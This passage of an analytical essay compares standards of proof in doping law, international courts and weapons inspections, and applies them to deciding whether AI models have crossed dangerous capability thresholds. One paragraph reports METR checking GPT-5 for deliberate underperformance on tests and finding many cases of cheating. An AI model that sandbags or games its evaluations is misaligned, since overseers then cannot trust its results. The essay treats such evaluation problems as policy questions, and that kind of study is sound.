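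Anthropic's safeguards go further than its findings. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the public version, Fable 5.1, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and applied the same expanded safeguards.

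gentic.news sees this gap between findings and safeguards as a flaw in the framework. But it can make sense to act before a question is settled, as sports bodies do when they provisionally suspend an athlete. The weakness is that the extra safeguards are voluntary, so another company in the same position could decide that "not crossed" means it need do nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a more formal solution for a government-run AI project. Staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that would stop development.

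### The European presumption

The European Union starts from training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The presumption is rebuttable, but the developer has to make the case that its model does not present such a risk. WADA's presumption that its tests are scientifically valid also shifts the burden of proof to the other side.

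A developer can count these operations precisely and estimate them before training begins. But Toh and Jain call training compute a coarse measure whose relation to capability changes as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. Toh and Jain would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities for the most powerful models.

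The presumption therefore helps decide which developers have extra legal duties, but it would be poor evidence that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. A model below the limit isn't necessarily safe either.

California's SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a company only for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard. It is therefore harder to show that a company with a vague threshold has broken the law.

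### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that repeatedly does something dangerous in a fair test has the ability to do it. If it fails, the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Researchers call the effort to do so elicitation.

Suppose a model with the ability would fail a badly run test 40% of the time, while a model without it would pass by fluke 1% of the time. A pass is 60 times as likely from a capable model (60% against 1%), but a failure is only about two and a half times as likely from an incapable one (99% against 40%). If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a pass makes it about 98% likely that the model has the ability, while a failure makes it only about 71% likely that it doesn't. If a better test cuts the capable model's failure rate to 5%, a failure makes it about 95% likely that the model lacks the ability.

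In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low.

The tests of Mythos 5.2 raised a similar problem in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account of a trial in which participants used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

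But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was. That supports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. But the participants also had significant practical problems, and Anthropic said the products and tools, rather than the model, might have caused them. A hostile team with better tools might have done better.

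MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision noted that most of the case for placing the model below CB-2 rested on its failures of judgement, ideas and technical guidance when people tested it. Such failures are better evidence than a low score alone, especially if the same weakness appears in one model after another, as Anthropic said it did in Opus 5.5. But they don't rule out that someone else could get more from the model than those testers did.

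Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might therefore finish with more, and a well-funded attacker would not stop at the testers' limit.

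A model may also underperform deliberately. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI review the model's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, so testers have to check successes as well as failures.

Even a perfectly run test can miss an ability if it has too few attempts. A model that completes the network attack 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of tests (0.8¹⁰). Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 below 5% after it failed all ten attempts, but ten attempts can't establish that. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or higher with 95% confidence would take 59 straight failures.

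### Fourteen successes in twenty trials

Suppose a law sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, and a model succeeds in 14 of 20 independent trials. The best estimate of its success rate is 70%, which looks comfortably above the threshold. But a model exactly at 50% would sometimes do as well by luck. Twenty trials can turn out in 1,048,576 ways (2²⁰), all equally likely for such a model, and 60,460 of them contain at least 14 successes:

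**60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 5.8%**

The chance that the model is below the threshold also depends on what was likely before the test, so it isn't simply 5.8%. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the result makes it about 96% likely that the model is above 50%. If the tribunal had good reason to think there was only a 10% chance beforehand that the model was above 50%, the figure is about 73%, assuming that all rates on the same side of 50% were equally likely. A tribunal that wanted to be 80% sure would find a crossing in the first case but not in the second.

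A rule-maker could add a margin, as WADA does with its decision limits, and require 15 successes. A model exactly at the threshold would reach 15 only about 2% of the time. But the rule would also miss a model with a true success rate of 70% about 58% of the time.

Running more trials gives stronger evidence, even if the estimated success rate stays at 70%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would get 28 or more successes in 40 trials only about 0.8% of the time.

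Testers must also fix the number of trials beforehand and report all of them. Someone who ran five sets of 20 trials on a model whose true success rate was exactly 50%, and reported only the set with the most successes, would have about a 26% chance of showing 14 or more. A developer who wanted the model to look safe could report only the set with the fewest.

### Does a single success settle it?

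Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards if it completes the whole 32-step network attack even once, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of trials the testers set in advance. They think this threshold is harder to dispute than a percentage such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend. It also marks a real change, since no model had completed the attack before 2026.

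They list these results, among others, to which the last column adds 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions | Plausible range for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Under the any-completion rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both cross the threshold. Under a 50% rule, GPT-5.5 probably would not, and Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 would be inconclusive, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well about 38% of the time. An earlier report on Mythos Preview gave 3 of 10. The difference could easily be luck, but it might change the decision under a 50% rule, while it makes no difference under the any-completion rule.

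Anterola and colleagues try to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. This condition adds nothing, because a single success always meets it. One completion in ten trials, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

Counting a single completion as crossing the threshold may be acceptable, since a model is unlikely to get through all 32 steps of the attack by accident. A genuine completion shows that the model can do the task, though not how often. But under this rule, the result depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and a 63% chance in a hundred, so a developer who wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer fewer trials.

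The rule also doesn't establish how well the simulation represents real attacks. Anterola and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of success in actual cybercrime, and they propose higher thresholds for finding new vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended systems. They intend the any-completion rule as a minimum trigger for safeguards, not as a decision on whether to release a model. A low bar is reasonable for that purpose because a false alarm does much less harm than a ban would.

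### Did the developer know?

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard this question can be. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

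This doesn't establish that Anthropic knew it had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not, according to Zinner. Anthropic also acknowledged uncertainty in the public version, where it said it was "less confident" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. But Anthropic knew there was a real chance that it had crossed the threshold, and said so more plainly in private than in public. A doping panel might call an athlete in that position reckless, but Anthropic's extra safeguards and its cooperation with METR would count against a finding that it had disregarded the risk.

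Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A tribunal would need to see that evidence, and even then it might not be able to tell what the company had believed.

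Sometimes a developer doesn't know that its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has told investors that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A law could make knowledge relevant only to the penalty, not to whether a violation occurred, as the Code does when a laboratory finds a prohibited substance. A law that punished only developers who knew would give developers a reason to test less.

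## What must be proved when the accused is a state or an organisation?

The party accused of crossing a capability threshold would usually be a company, but under an international agreement it might be a government. Article 3.1 of the Code was written for individuals. Sports law has a separate rule for organisations, and the courts and inspectors who deal with states have several more.

### The rule for signatories

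National agencies, international federations and other signatories must run testing programmes that meet WADA's requirements. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories*, a signatory that denies an allegation of non-compliance can have CAS decide the matter. WADA then has to prove the allegation only "on the balance of probabilities", whereas to ban an athlete for doping it would have to prove its case to the standard of comfortable satisfaction.

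WADA's marked-up 2025 text, which shows every change from the 2024 edition, leaves the burden and standard of proof unchanged, and the edition in force in 2018 had the same rule.

WADA changed the burden of proof for signatories that want to be reinstated. Under the 2024 edition, if a signatory said it had met all the conditions and WADA disagreed, WADA had to prove that the signatory had not met them. From January 2027 the signatory must prove that it has met them, again on the balance of probabilities. A panel that finds the two sides equally persuasive will therefore have to decide for WADA.

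Most allegations never have to be proved. A signatory has 21 days to dispute WADA's formal notice and must send 5,000 Swiss francs with its reply, although WADA can waive the payment. Missing the deadline counts as admitting everything. The signatory can also offer a plan to correct the problem within four months, or nine if it has to change its rules or a law. Even after a case has gone to CAS, WADA may agree to end it if the signatory corrects the problem, whereas an athlete can't undo a positive test.

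The obligation to comply is "absolute". A signatory can't get lighter consequences by showing that it meant well, but WADA can ask for heavier ones if the signatory was at fault.

### WADA v RUSADA

Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, was the accused in the largest case of this kind. WADA declared it non-compliant in 2015, after investigators found widespread doping in Russian athletics. When WADA reinstated it in September 2018, one condition was that RUSADA and the sports ministry get WADA the authentic data from the former Moscow laboratory by the end of the year. WADA hoped to use the data to identify athletes whose positive tests the laboratory had hidden.

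WADA's team copied the laboratory's data in January 2019, and its forensic experts then found signs of tampering. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), on 17 December 2018 somebody turned the laboratory system's clock back to November 2015 and altered files, so that the changes would look three years old. The same day, somebody deleted at least 450 backups of the database, overwrote the empty disk space to prevent recovery, and erased the record of the commands. Another 19,982 files and folders disappeared in the first nine days of January.

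On 8 January somebody replaced the database with an older version while the clock was set to May 2015. The person then tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, which set the clock to 1 August 2019.

WADA called the laboratory's internal messages its "smoking gun". Compared with a 2015 copy of the database that a whistleblower had given WADA, the 2019 version had ten extra messages, 25 missing ones and three that differed. The changes made it look as if the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had extorted money from athletes. Rodchenkov was the main source of the allegation that the Russian state had organised the doping.

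RUSADA's expert reasonably objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy, and a comparison with a forged copy would prove nothing. But WADA's experts had recovered deleted fragments from the Moscow system, and these matched the copy. The panel found enough tampering to decide the case without the copy, and only then used the copy to support the remaining allegations about the messages.

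The laboratory's system administrator admitted resetting the clock and deleting files and logs, but said that this was routine maintenance. RUSADA accepted that he had done most of what WADA's experts described and disputed only the purpose. He did not testify. The panel was told on the eve of the hearing that he had severe pneumonia, but it received no medical evidence. When it weighed his statement, it took into account that he had not been cross-examined.

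RUSADA and some other parties wanted the panel to apply the general standard of Swiss law, "strict" or "full" proof, which requires a court to be convinced on objective grounds. The panel held that the balance of probabilities applied, but said that WADA had met the Swiss standard as well. The choice of standard therefore didn't affect the outcome, as it hadn't in *De Bruin* and *Montgomery*. The case is good authority on which standard applies to a signatory, but it doesn't show how a panel would treat evidence that only just met that standard.

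What WADA had to prove mattered much more. RUSADA had no control over the laboratory, which a federal investigative body had sealed, and WADA did not claim that RUSADA had touched the data. The panel held that this was no defence, because RUSADA had promised a result and had not delivered it. The panel reasoned that if an agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government, governments willing to interfere would face no consequences. WADA therefore never had to prove who had tampered with the data, and it probably couldn't have.

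WADA had asked for four years of consequences. CAS imposed two, according to Mondaq's *The Court of Arbitration for Sport Reduces Russia's Doping Ban*. Russians could compete at major events as neutral athletes, with limited use of the national colours and the name "Russia". RUSADA (2021) said it strongly disagreed with the findings about the data, but did not challenge the award.

### Should organisations be easier to convict?

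Suppose the evidence makes it 65% likely that an agency handed over false data, and 65% likely that one of its athletes used EPO. WADA should win its case against the agency and lose its case against the athlete. Under the rule for signatories, a false finding and a missed violation count as equally bad.

There are good reasons not to set a high standard of proof for an anti-doping agency. Unlike an athlete, an agency has no short career to lose, and it can often regain its status within months. If a corrupt agency escapes sanction, every athlete it protects can go on doping, so missing its violation may do more harm than missing any one athlete's. The agency and its government also tend to hold the records, and a high standard would reward them for destroying the evidence.

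The best objection is that measures against an organisation also affect people who weren't accused of anything. Forty-three Russian athletes, including a ten-year-old skateboarder, joined the RUSADA case in two groups and argued that WADA was punishing them without finding them at fault. The Court of Arbitration for Sport replied that the measures were not sanctions against the athletes, because they were not a response to anything the athletes had done. That answers the legal point, but an athlete could still miss the Olympics because of the measures.

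However, a higher standard of proof would do little for these athletes. They were harmed because they were Russian, and would have been harmed just as much if the panel had been 99% sure about the data. Because a stricter standard protects innocent people only from mistaken findings, protecting them from the side effects of a correct finding requires limits on the consequences. WADA's rules therefore require the panel to consider first whether unaffected athletes could compete as neutrals.

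### Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its statute doesn't specify a standard of proof, so the judges have set one case by case. In serious cases they have required far more than a balance of probabilities.

The first case that the International Court of Justice decided arose on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded. In its 1949 judgment, the court found this evidence insufficient because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

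Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court would not presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, and it left the burden of proof with Britain. But it recognised that a state which controls a territory also controls most of the evidence there. It therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

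The facts met that test. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had complained about foreign ships using it. The court appointed experts, who went to the coast, tested what lookouts could see and hear at night, and concluded that a normal watch would have noticed the minelaying. The court found that the mines could not have been laid "without the knowledge of the Albanian Government", and that Albania should have warned the ships. It set compensation at nearly £844,000.

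So Albania's control over the evidence affected how Britain could prove its case, but not how convinced the judges had to be. Doping panels do something similar when a sports body has no power to compel testimony. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but it succeeded on the more modest of its two accusations, which didn't require that proof.

### Bosnia v Serbia

The ICJ linked the certainty required to the gravity of the accusation more explicitly in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Herzegovina's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the war of 1992–95. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because the case concerned a breach of treaty, not a criminal charge. Serbia argued that the proof should leave no room for reasonable doubt.

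The court cited *Corfu Channel* and held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". The judges had to be "fully convinced" both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. For Bosnia's lesser claim, that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, they required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

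That wording is closer to the sliding scale of *Romanova* than to *Lipkin*, because the required certainty itself depends on the seriousness of the charge. The ICJ has never said how little certainty is enough for the least serious charges.

The judges were fully convinced that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The judges relied heavily on the findings of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had heard the witnesses. But they did not find that Serbia had directed the killings, and they rejected the claim that it was complicit. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army substantial aid, but Bosnia had not established "beyond any doubt" that Serbia's leaders were clearly aware, when they supplied it, that genocide was happening or about to happen.

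The standard of proof may have decided that point. A court applying the balance of probabilities could have asked whether Belgrade more likely knew than not, and the judges thought Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk. That awareness was enough for the lesser claim, that Serbia had failed to prevent the killings. Serbia became the first state the court had found in breach of the Genocide Convention, for that failure and for not arresting the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić.

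Serbia had also withheld parts of its Supreme Defence Council's minutes, citing national security. Bosnia asked the court to demand complete copies, but the court declined, saying that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. This is hard to reconcile with *Corfu Channel*. A court that must be fully convinced of what a government knew, but won't order that government to disclose its records, is very unlikely to rule against a careful government.

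The court ordered Serbia to hand over suspects and cooperate with the criminal tribunal, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have prevented the genocide.

### "Clear and convincing evidence"

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission chose a lower standard for allegations that were also very grave. The two countries set it up in December 2000 to settle claims from their border war, and it heard cases about the killing of prisoners, rape and the expulsion of civilians.

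In its first awards, issued in 2003 on prisoners of war, the commission required "clear and convincing evidence", partly because the claims were so grave. It refused to apply the higher criminal standard because it was deciding whether states had broken international law, not whether individuals were guilty. It said that very serious allegations did not fundamentally change the quantity of evidence required.

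One of the commission's smaller findings concerned the Stela of Matara, an ancient stone obelisk in Eritrea that an explosion toppled in May 2000, while Ethiopian troops occupied the area. The commission had no evidence that superiors had ordered it and could not say which soldiers had done it, but still held Ethiopia responsible as the occupying power. It didn't need to identify the culprit because a state is responsible for what its soldiers do, whereas a doping panel couldn't ban a whole squad for one unidentified member's cheating.

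The commission accepted less rigorous proof of the amount of damages, because wartime records were poor and it thought serious violations should not go uncompensated for that reason. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The bodies that investigated chemical attacks in Syria had no power to punish anyone. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees. At first, OPCW inspectors could only establish whether an attack had happened. In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, to find out who was responsible. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls this task unique in the history of both organisations' chemical weapons investigations.

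The Mechanism graded its evidence as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", and would not name a culprit on anything weaker. The lowest grade required credible and reliable evidence. Grades give readers more information than a bare finding, so a government can treat an overwhelming case differently from one that just qualifies. In its August 2016 report, the Mechanism wanted more evidence about a chlorine attack at Qmenas in March 2015. It found against Syrian forces two months later.

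The Mechanism's best-known finding concerned Khan Shaykhun, where sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017. The Mechanism examined the crater, evidence of aircraft in the area and the chemistry of the samples, which matched sarin made from Syria's stockpile of ingredients. It also reported conflicting evidence, including hospital records that showed some patients arriving before the attack. In October it said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, although "confident" isn't one of its three grades.

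Russia, Syria's ally, was not convinced by the OPCW-UN Mechanism's report on Khan Shaykhun. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, a chemical weapons expert complained that the report left out contradictory interviews and that experts had found the satellite images inconclusive. Russia had objected to earlier findings too. A foreign ministry official told TASS that the evidence against Damascus came from opposition sympathisers and was not convincing enough to justify sanctions. Within a month of the Khan Shaykhun report, Russian vetoes had ended the Mechanism's mandate. By then it had attributed six incidents to Syria or the Islamic State group, and the Security Council had imposed no sanctions for any of them.

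In June 2018 the member states of the OPCW voted to set up their own Investigation and Identification Team, which applies a lower standard, "reasonable grounds". According to OPCW (2020), the team needs sufficient and reliable information that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The team considers this akin to "reasonable suspicion" and compares it to what the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant.

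The team's first report covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria refused to let the team in, and the team had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. It interviewed 20 people, consulted forensic institutes, and had laboratories analyse samples. It concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian air force jets had dropped sarin bombs on two days and that, between those attacks, a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital.

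But the team seems to have been much surer than its standard required, because it called these conclusions "the only ones that could reasonably be reached". That wording seems closer to the standard of proof in *Corfu Channel* than to the one for an arrest warrant. The team was less confident about who had given the orders, and it named no chain of command.

The OPCW also said that the team could not make a final finding of non-compliance because that decision belonged to the member states. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the report as the first in which the organisation's staff formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. It did not, and in April 2021, after a second report, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights in the organisation.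 Elected governments and dictatorships had voted on a question of fact, and many probably voted with their allies.

The team's access to Syria improved only after the government fell in December 2024. For its report on the 2018 Douma attack, in which chlorine killed 43 people the team could name, it had 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples but could not visit the sites (OPCW, 2023). For its fifth report, on a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, the new authorities gave it full access to the country and original documents, which OPCW (2026) calls the first such cooperation. The team again found "reasonable grounds", wording that doesn't show whether the extra evidence made it more confident. The Mechanism's grades would have allowed it to report any increase in confidence.

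Evidence found since then tends to support the earlier findings. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, writes that material recovered in Syria includes a chemical used in production and types of bomb compatible with those used in the attacks. This doesn't show that a low standard is generally safe, because Syria was already the obvious suspect and the team's evidence went well beyond suspicion.

Another risk is that readers will miss the qualification. The European Union's statement on Kafr Zeita, EEAS's *Syria* (2026), begins by saying that the OPCW "found Syrian Arab Air Force responsible". The words "reasonable grounds" appear in the next sentence, which many news readers would never reach.

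### "Not able to verify"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a state to the UN Security Council without finding that the state diverted nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA's board may report a state if the board finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons.

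North Korea was the first important test. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations, so there might be more plutonium than North Korea had declared. Satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

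On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and declared that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. It did not say that North Korea was making a bomb or how much plutonium was missing. The Security Council called on the country to admit inspectors but did not impose sanctions then. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

It is much easier to prove that an inspection agency can't verify a state's compliance than to prove that the state has diverted nuclear material. Suppose the prior probability that a state is hiding plutonium is 20%, that a guilty state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time, and that an innocent one would refuse 30% of the time to protect military secrets. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of hidden plutonium to only about 43%, which wouldn't satisfy even the balance of probabilities.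 But it is certain that the state refused the inspection and that the agency therefore can't verify its compliance.

People may mistake the second finding for the first. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors had a long list of unanswered questions about the country's chemical and biological weapons. The United States took the gaps as signs of hidden stockpiles, but the team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles. Iraq had failed to account for its old weapons, mostly because it had destroyed them without keeping proper records.

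### What goes with a higher or lower standard?

| Accused | Question | Standard | Who bears the burden | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An athlete | Did she break a doping rule? | Comfortable satisfaction | The anti-doping organisation | Often a four-year ban |
| RUSADA, 2020 | Did WADA receive authentic data? | Balance of probabilities | WADA | Two years of restrictions on Russian sport |
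| Albania, 1949 | Did it know about the mines? | No room for reasonable doubt | Britain | Compensation |
| Serbia, 2007 | Was it responsible for genocide? | Fully conclusive evidence | Bosnia | None on this charge; cooperation orders for failing to prevent and punish |
| Ethiopia, 2004 | Did its troops topple the stela? | Clear and convincing evidence | Eritrea | Compensation |
| Syria, 2017 (Joint Investigative Mechanism) | Did it release sarin at Khan Shaykhun? | At least "sufficient" evidence | Nobody formally; the investigators had to find enough evidence | None from the Security Council |
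| Syria, 2020 (OPCW team) | Did its aircraft attack Ltamenah? | Reasonable grounds | Nobody formally, as above | Loss of voting rights, by a separate vote |
| North Korea, 1993 | Could inspectors rule out diversion? | None stated | In effect, North Korea | Referral to the Security Council |

The gravity of the charge explains less of this than the ICJ's language suggests. Few accusations are graver than using sarin on a town, yet the OPCW team has the lowest stated standard in the table. Unlike the ICJ, the team leaves the final decision to others. A suspicion is enough to start a process in which others will review the case, as with an arrest warrant or an athlete's provisional suspension. But this defence of a low standard is only as strong as the later stage, which at the OPCW was a vote.

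Finality doesn't explain everything either. CAS's decision on RUSADA was final, yet WADA had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, probably because an organisation can correct its failure and regain its status. Who set up the investigating body may also matter. The Security Council's Mechanism applied a higher standard of proof than the OPCW's own team, although both were investigating the same kind of attack in the same country.

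When the accused controls the evidence, courts and rule-makers almost never lower the stated standard of proof. Instead, they allow bolder inferences, as in *Corfu Channel*, or make the accused prove its own compliance, as WADA will do with reinstatement. The most effective method has been to require the accused to open its records, then charge it with breach if it doesn't. RUSADA and North Korea both lost on such charges. This method suits cases where the accused holds nearly all the evidence, provided the consequence fits the failure to cooperate and not the worse offence it may be hiding.

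The severity of the response is the weakest guide to the standard of proof. The ICJ's most demanding standard led to no payment, while a reasonable suspicion contributed to Syria losing its vote. The most violent responses came before any finding. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the Mechanism reported. It bombed Syria again with Britain and France a week after Douma, before the OPCW's inspectors had reached the site.

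## Which standard should govern a finding against an AI model?

Suppose a regulator suspects that a new model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. The accusation is serious enough to call for strong proof, because if it is wrong, the developer may lose a product that took years to build, and everyone else may lose whatever good the model would have done. But if it is right, many people could die while the regulator waits for strong proof, so the seriousness of the danger calls for acting on weak proof.

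Doping panels rarely face this conflict so sharply. A missed violation is unfair to rivals, but nobody's life depends on how quickly the panel decides.

Under Article 3.1, a panel must bear in mind "the seriousness of the allegation", but this doesn't settle whether the seriousness of the accusation or of the danger should carry more weight. CAS panels have taken the phrase as a reason to require more evidence. One of the reasons in *Lipkin* was that serious allegations are less likely to be true, but that hardly applies to AI. Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so a model becomes more likely to cross a capability threshold over time, however grave that would be. The other reason was that the consequences are serious, but when a model may be dangerous, an error either way has serious consequences.

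It helps to separate a finding about the model from an accusation against the developer. A finding that a model can do something dangerous is not a charge of misconduct, just as a positive sample doesn't show that an athlete meant to cheat. It becomes one if combined with a finding that the developer knew and released the model anyway.

### What each mistake would cost

Under the error-cost formula, a tribunal should act when the probability that a model crossed the threshold exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M), where C_F is the harm from a false finding and C_M the harm from a missed violation. If missing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as halting a safe one, the regulator should order a halt when that probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a wrongful fine would be three times as bad as failing to impose a deserved one, the regulator should impose a fine only when the probability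 exceeds 3/4, or 75%.

Both figures can apply to the same model at the same time. If there is a 40% probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold, the regulator should stop the release but not fine the company. Once the halt has protected the public, not imposing a fine weakens deterrence but doesn't help anyone obtain a weapon.

The figure of 20 needs more justification than it usually gets. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB-53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a needless one-month halt costs $50 million, then $1 billion of damage is 20 times as bad. But a missed threshold crossing doesn't always end in disaster, because someone must also try to misuse the model and succeed.

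Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm that each success does. They then adjust the result for how freely people can use the model. The table applies the same idea to the halt, with invented probabilities:

| Who can use the model | Chance that a missed crossing leads to $1 billion of harm | Expected cost of missing it | Halt if the probability of a crossing exceeds |
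|---|---|---|---|
| Selected customers | 1% | $10 million | 83% |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 10% | $100 million | 33% |
| Anyone, by downloading it | 50% | $500 million | 9% |

Quoting the 5% figure for all three means treating the worst case as certain. But many people fear much worse than $1 billion of damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion pandemic has an expected cost of $10 billion, which would justify a halt if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 0.5%. Almost any suspicion about almost any advanced model would meet that standard.

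The formula is therefore more useful for exposing assumptions than for producing a number. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber figures illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to set any numerical threshold from expected harm.

### When a halt can be undone

A temporary halt needs less proof mainly when somebody uses the time to learn more. People often argue that a short halt needs little proof because it imposes little burden, but it also gives little protection. If a one-month halt imposes a twelfth of the burden of a one-year halt and prevents a twelfth of the harm, the ratio of burden to harm prevented stays the same, and so does the probability that justifies acting.

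Suppose permanently blocking a safe model does 60 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 100. If no further evidence will arrive, the regulator should block the model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 37.5% (60/160).

Now let the regulator halt the release for a month, at a cost of 2 units if the model is safe, and run a better test. The test misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Halting a safe model then costs 5 units on average: 2 for the delay, plus a 5% chance of losing 60. Halting a dangerous model costs 10 units on average, because the test misses it one time in ten. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, halting and testing is better than releasing the model at once when

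**5 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* < 100 × *p***

which means when *p* is above 5/95, or about 5%. A 10% suspicion would therefore justify a month of testing but not a permanent block.

A lower standard of proof for a temporary halt works only if the halt ends. Halep had already been unable to compete for more than a year when CAS cut her ban to nine months. If a regulator can keep renewing a temporary halt, it can stop a model permanently with only the evidence required for a short halt. The law therefore needs to set an end date, after which the regulator must meet a higher standard or lift the halt.

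Some releases can't be undone. A company can shut off access to a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them. This is a good reason to require less proof to halt a release before publication.

### One standard for every finding

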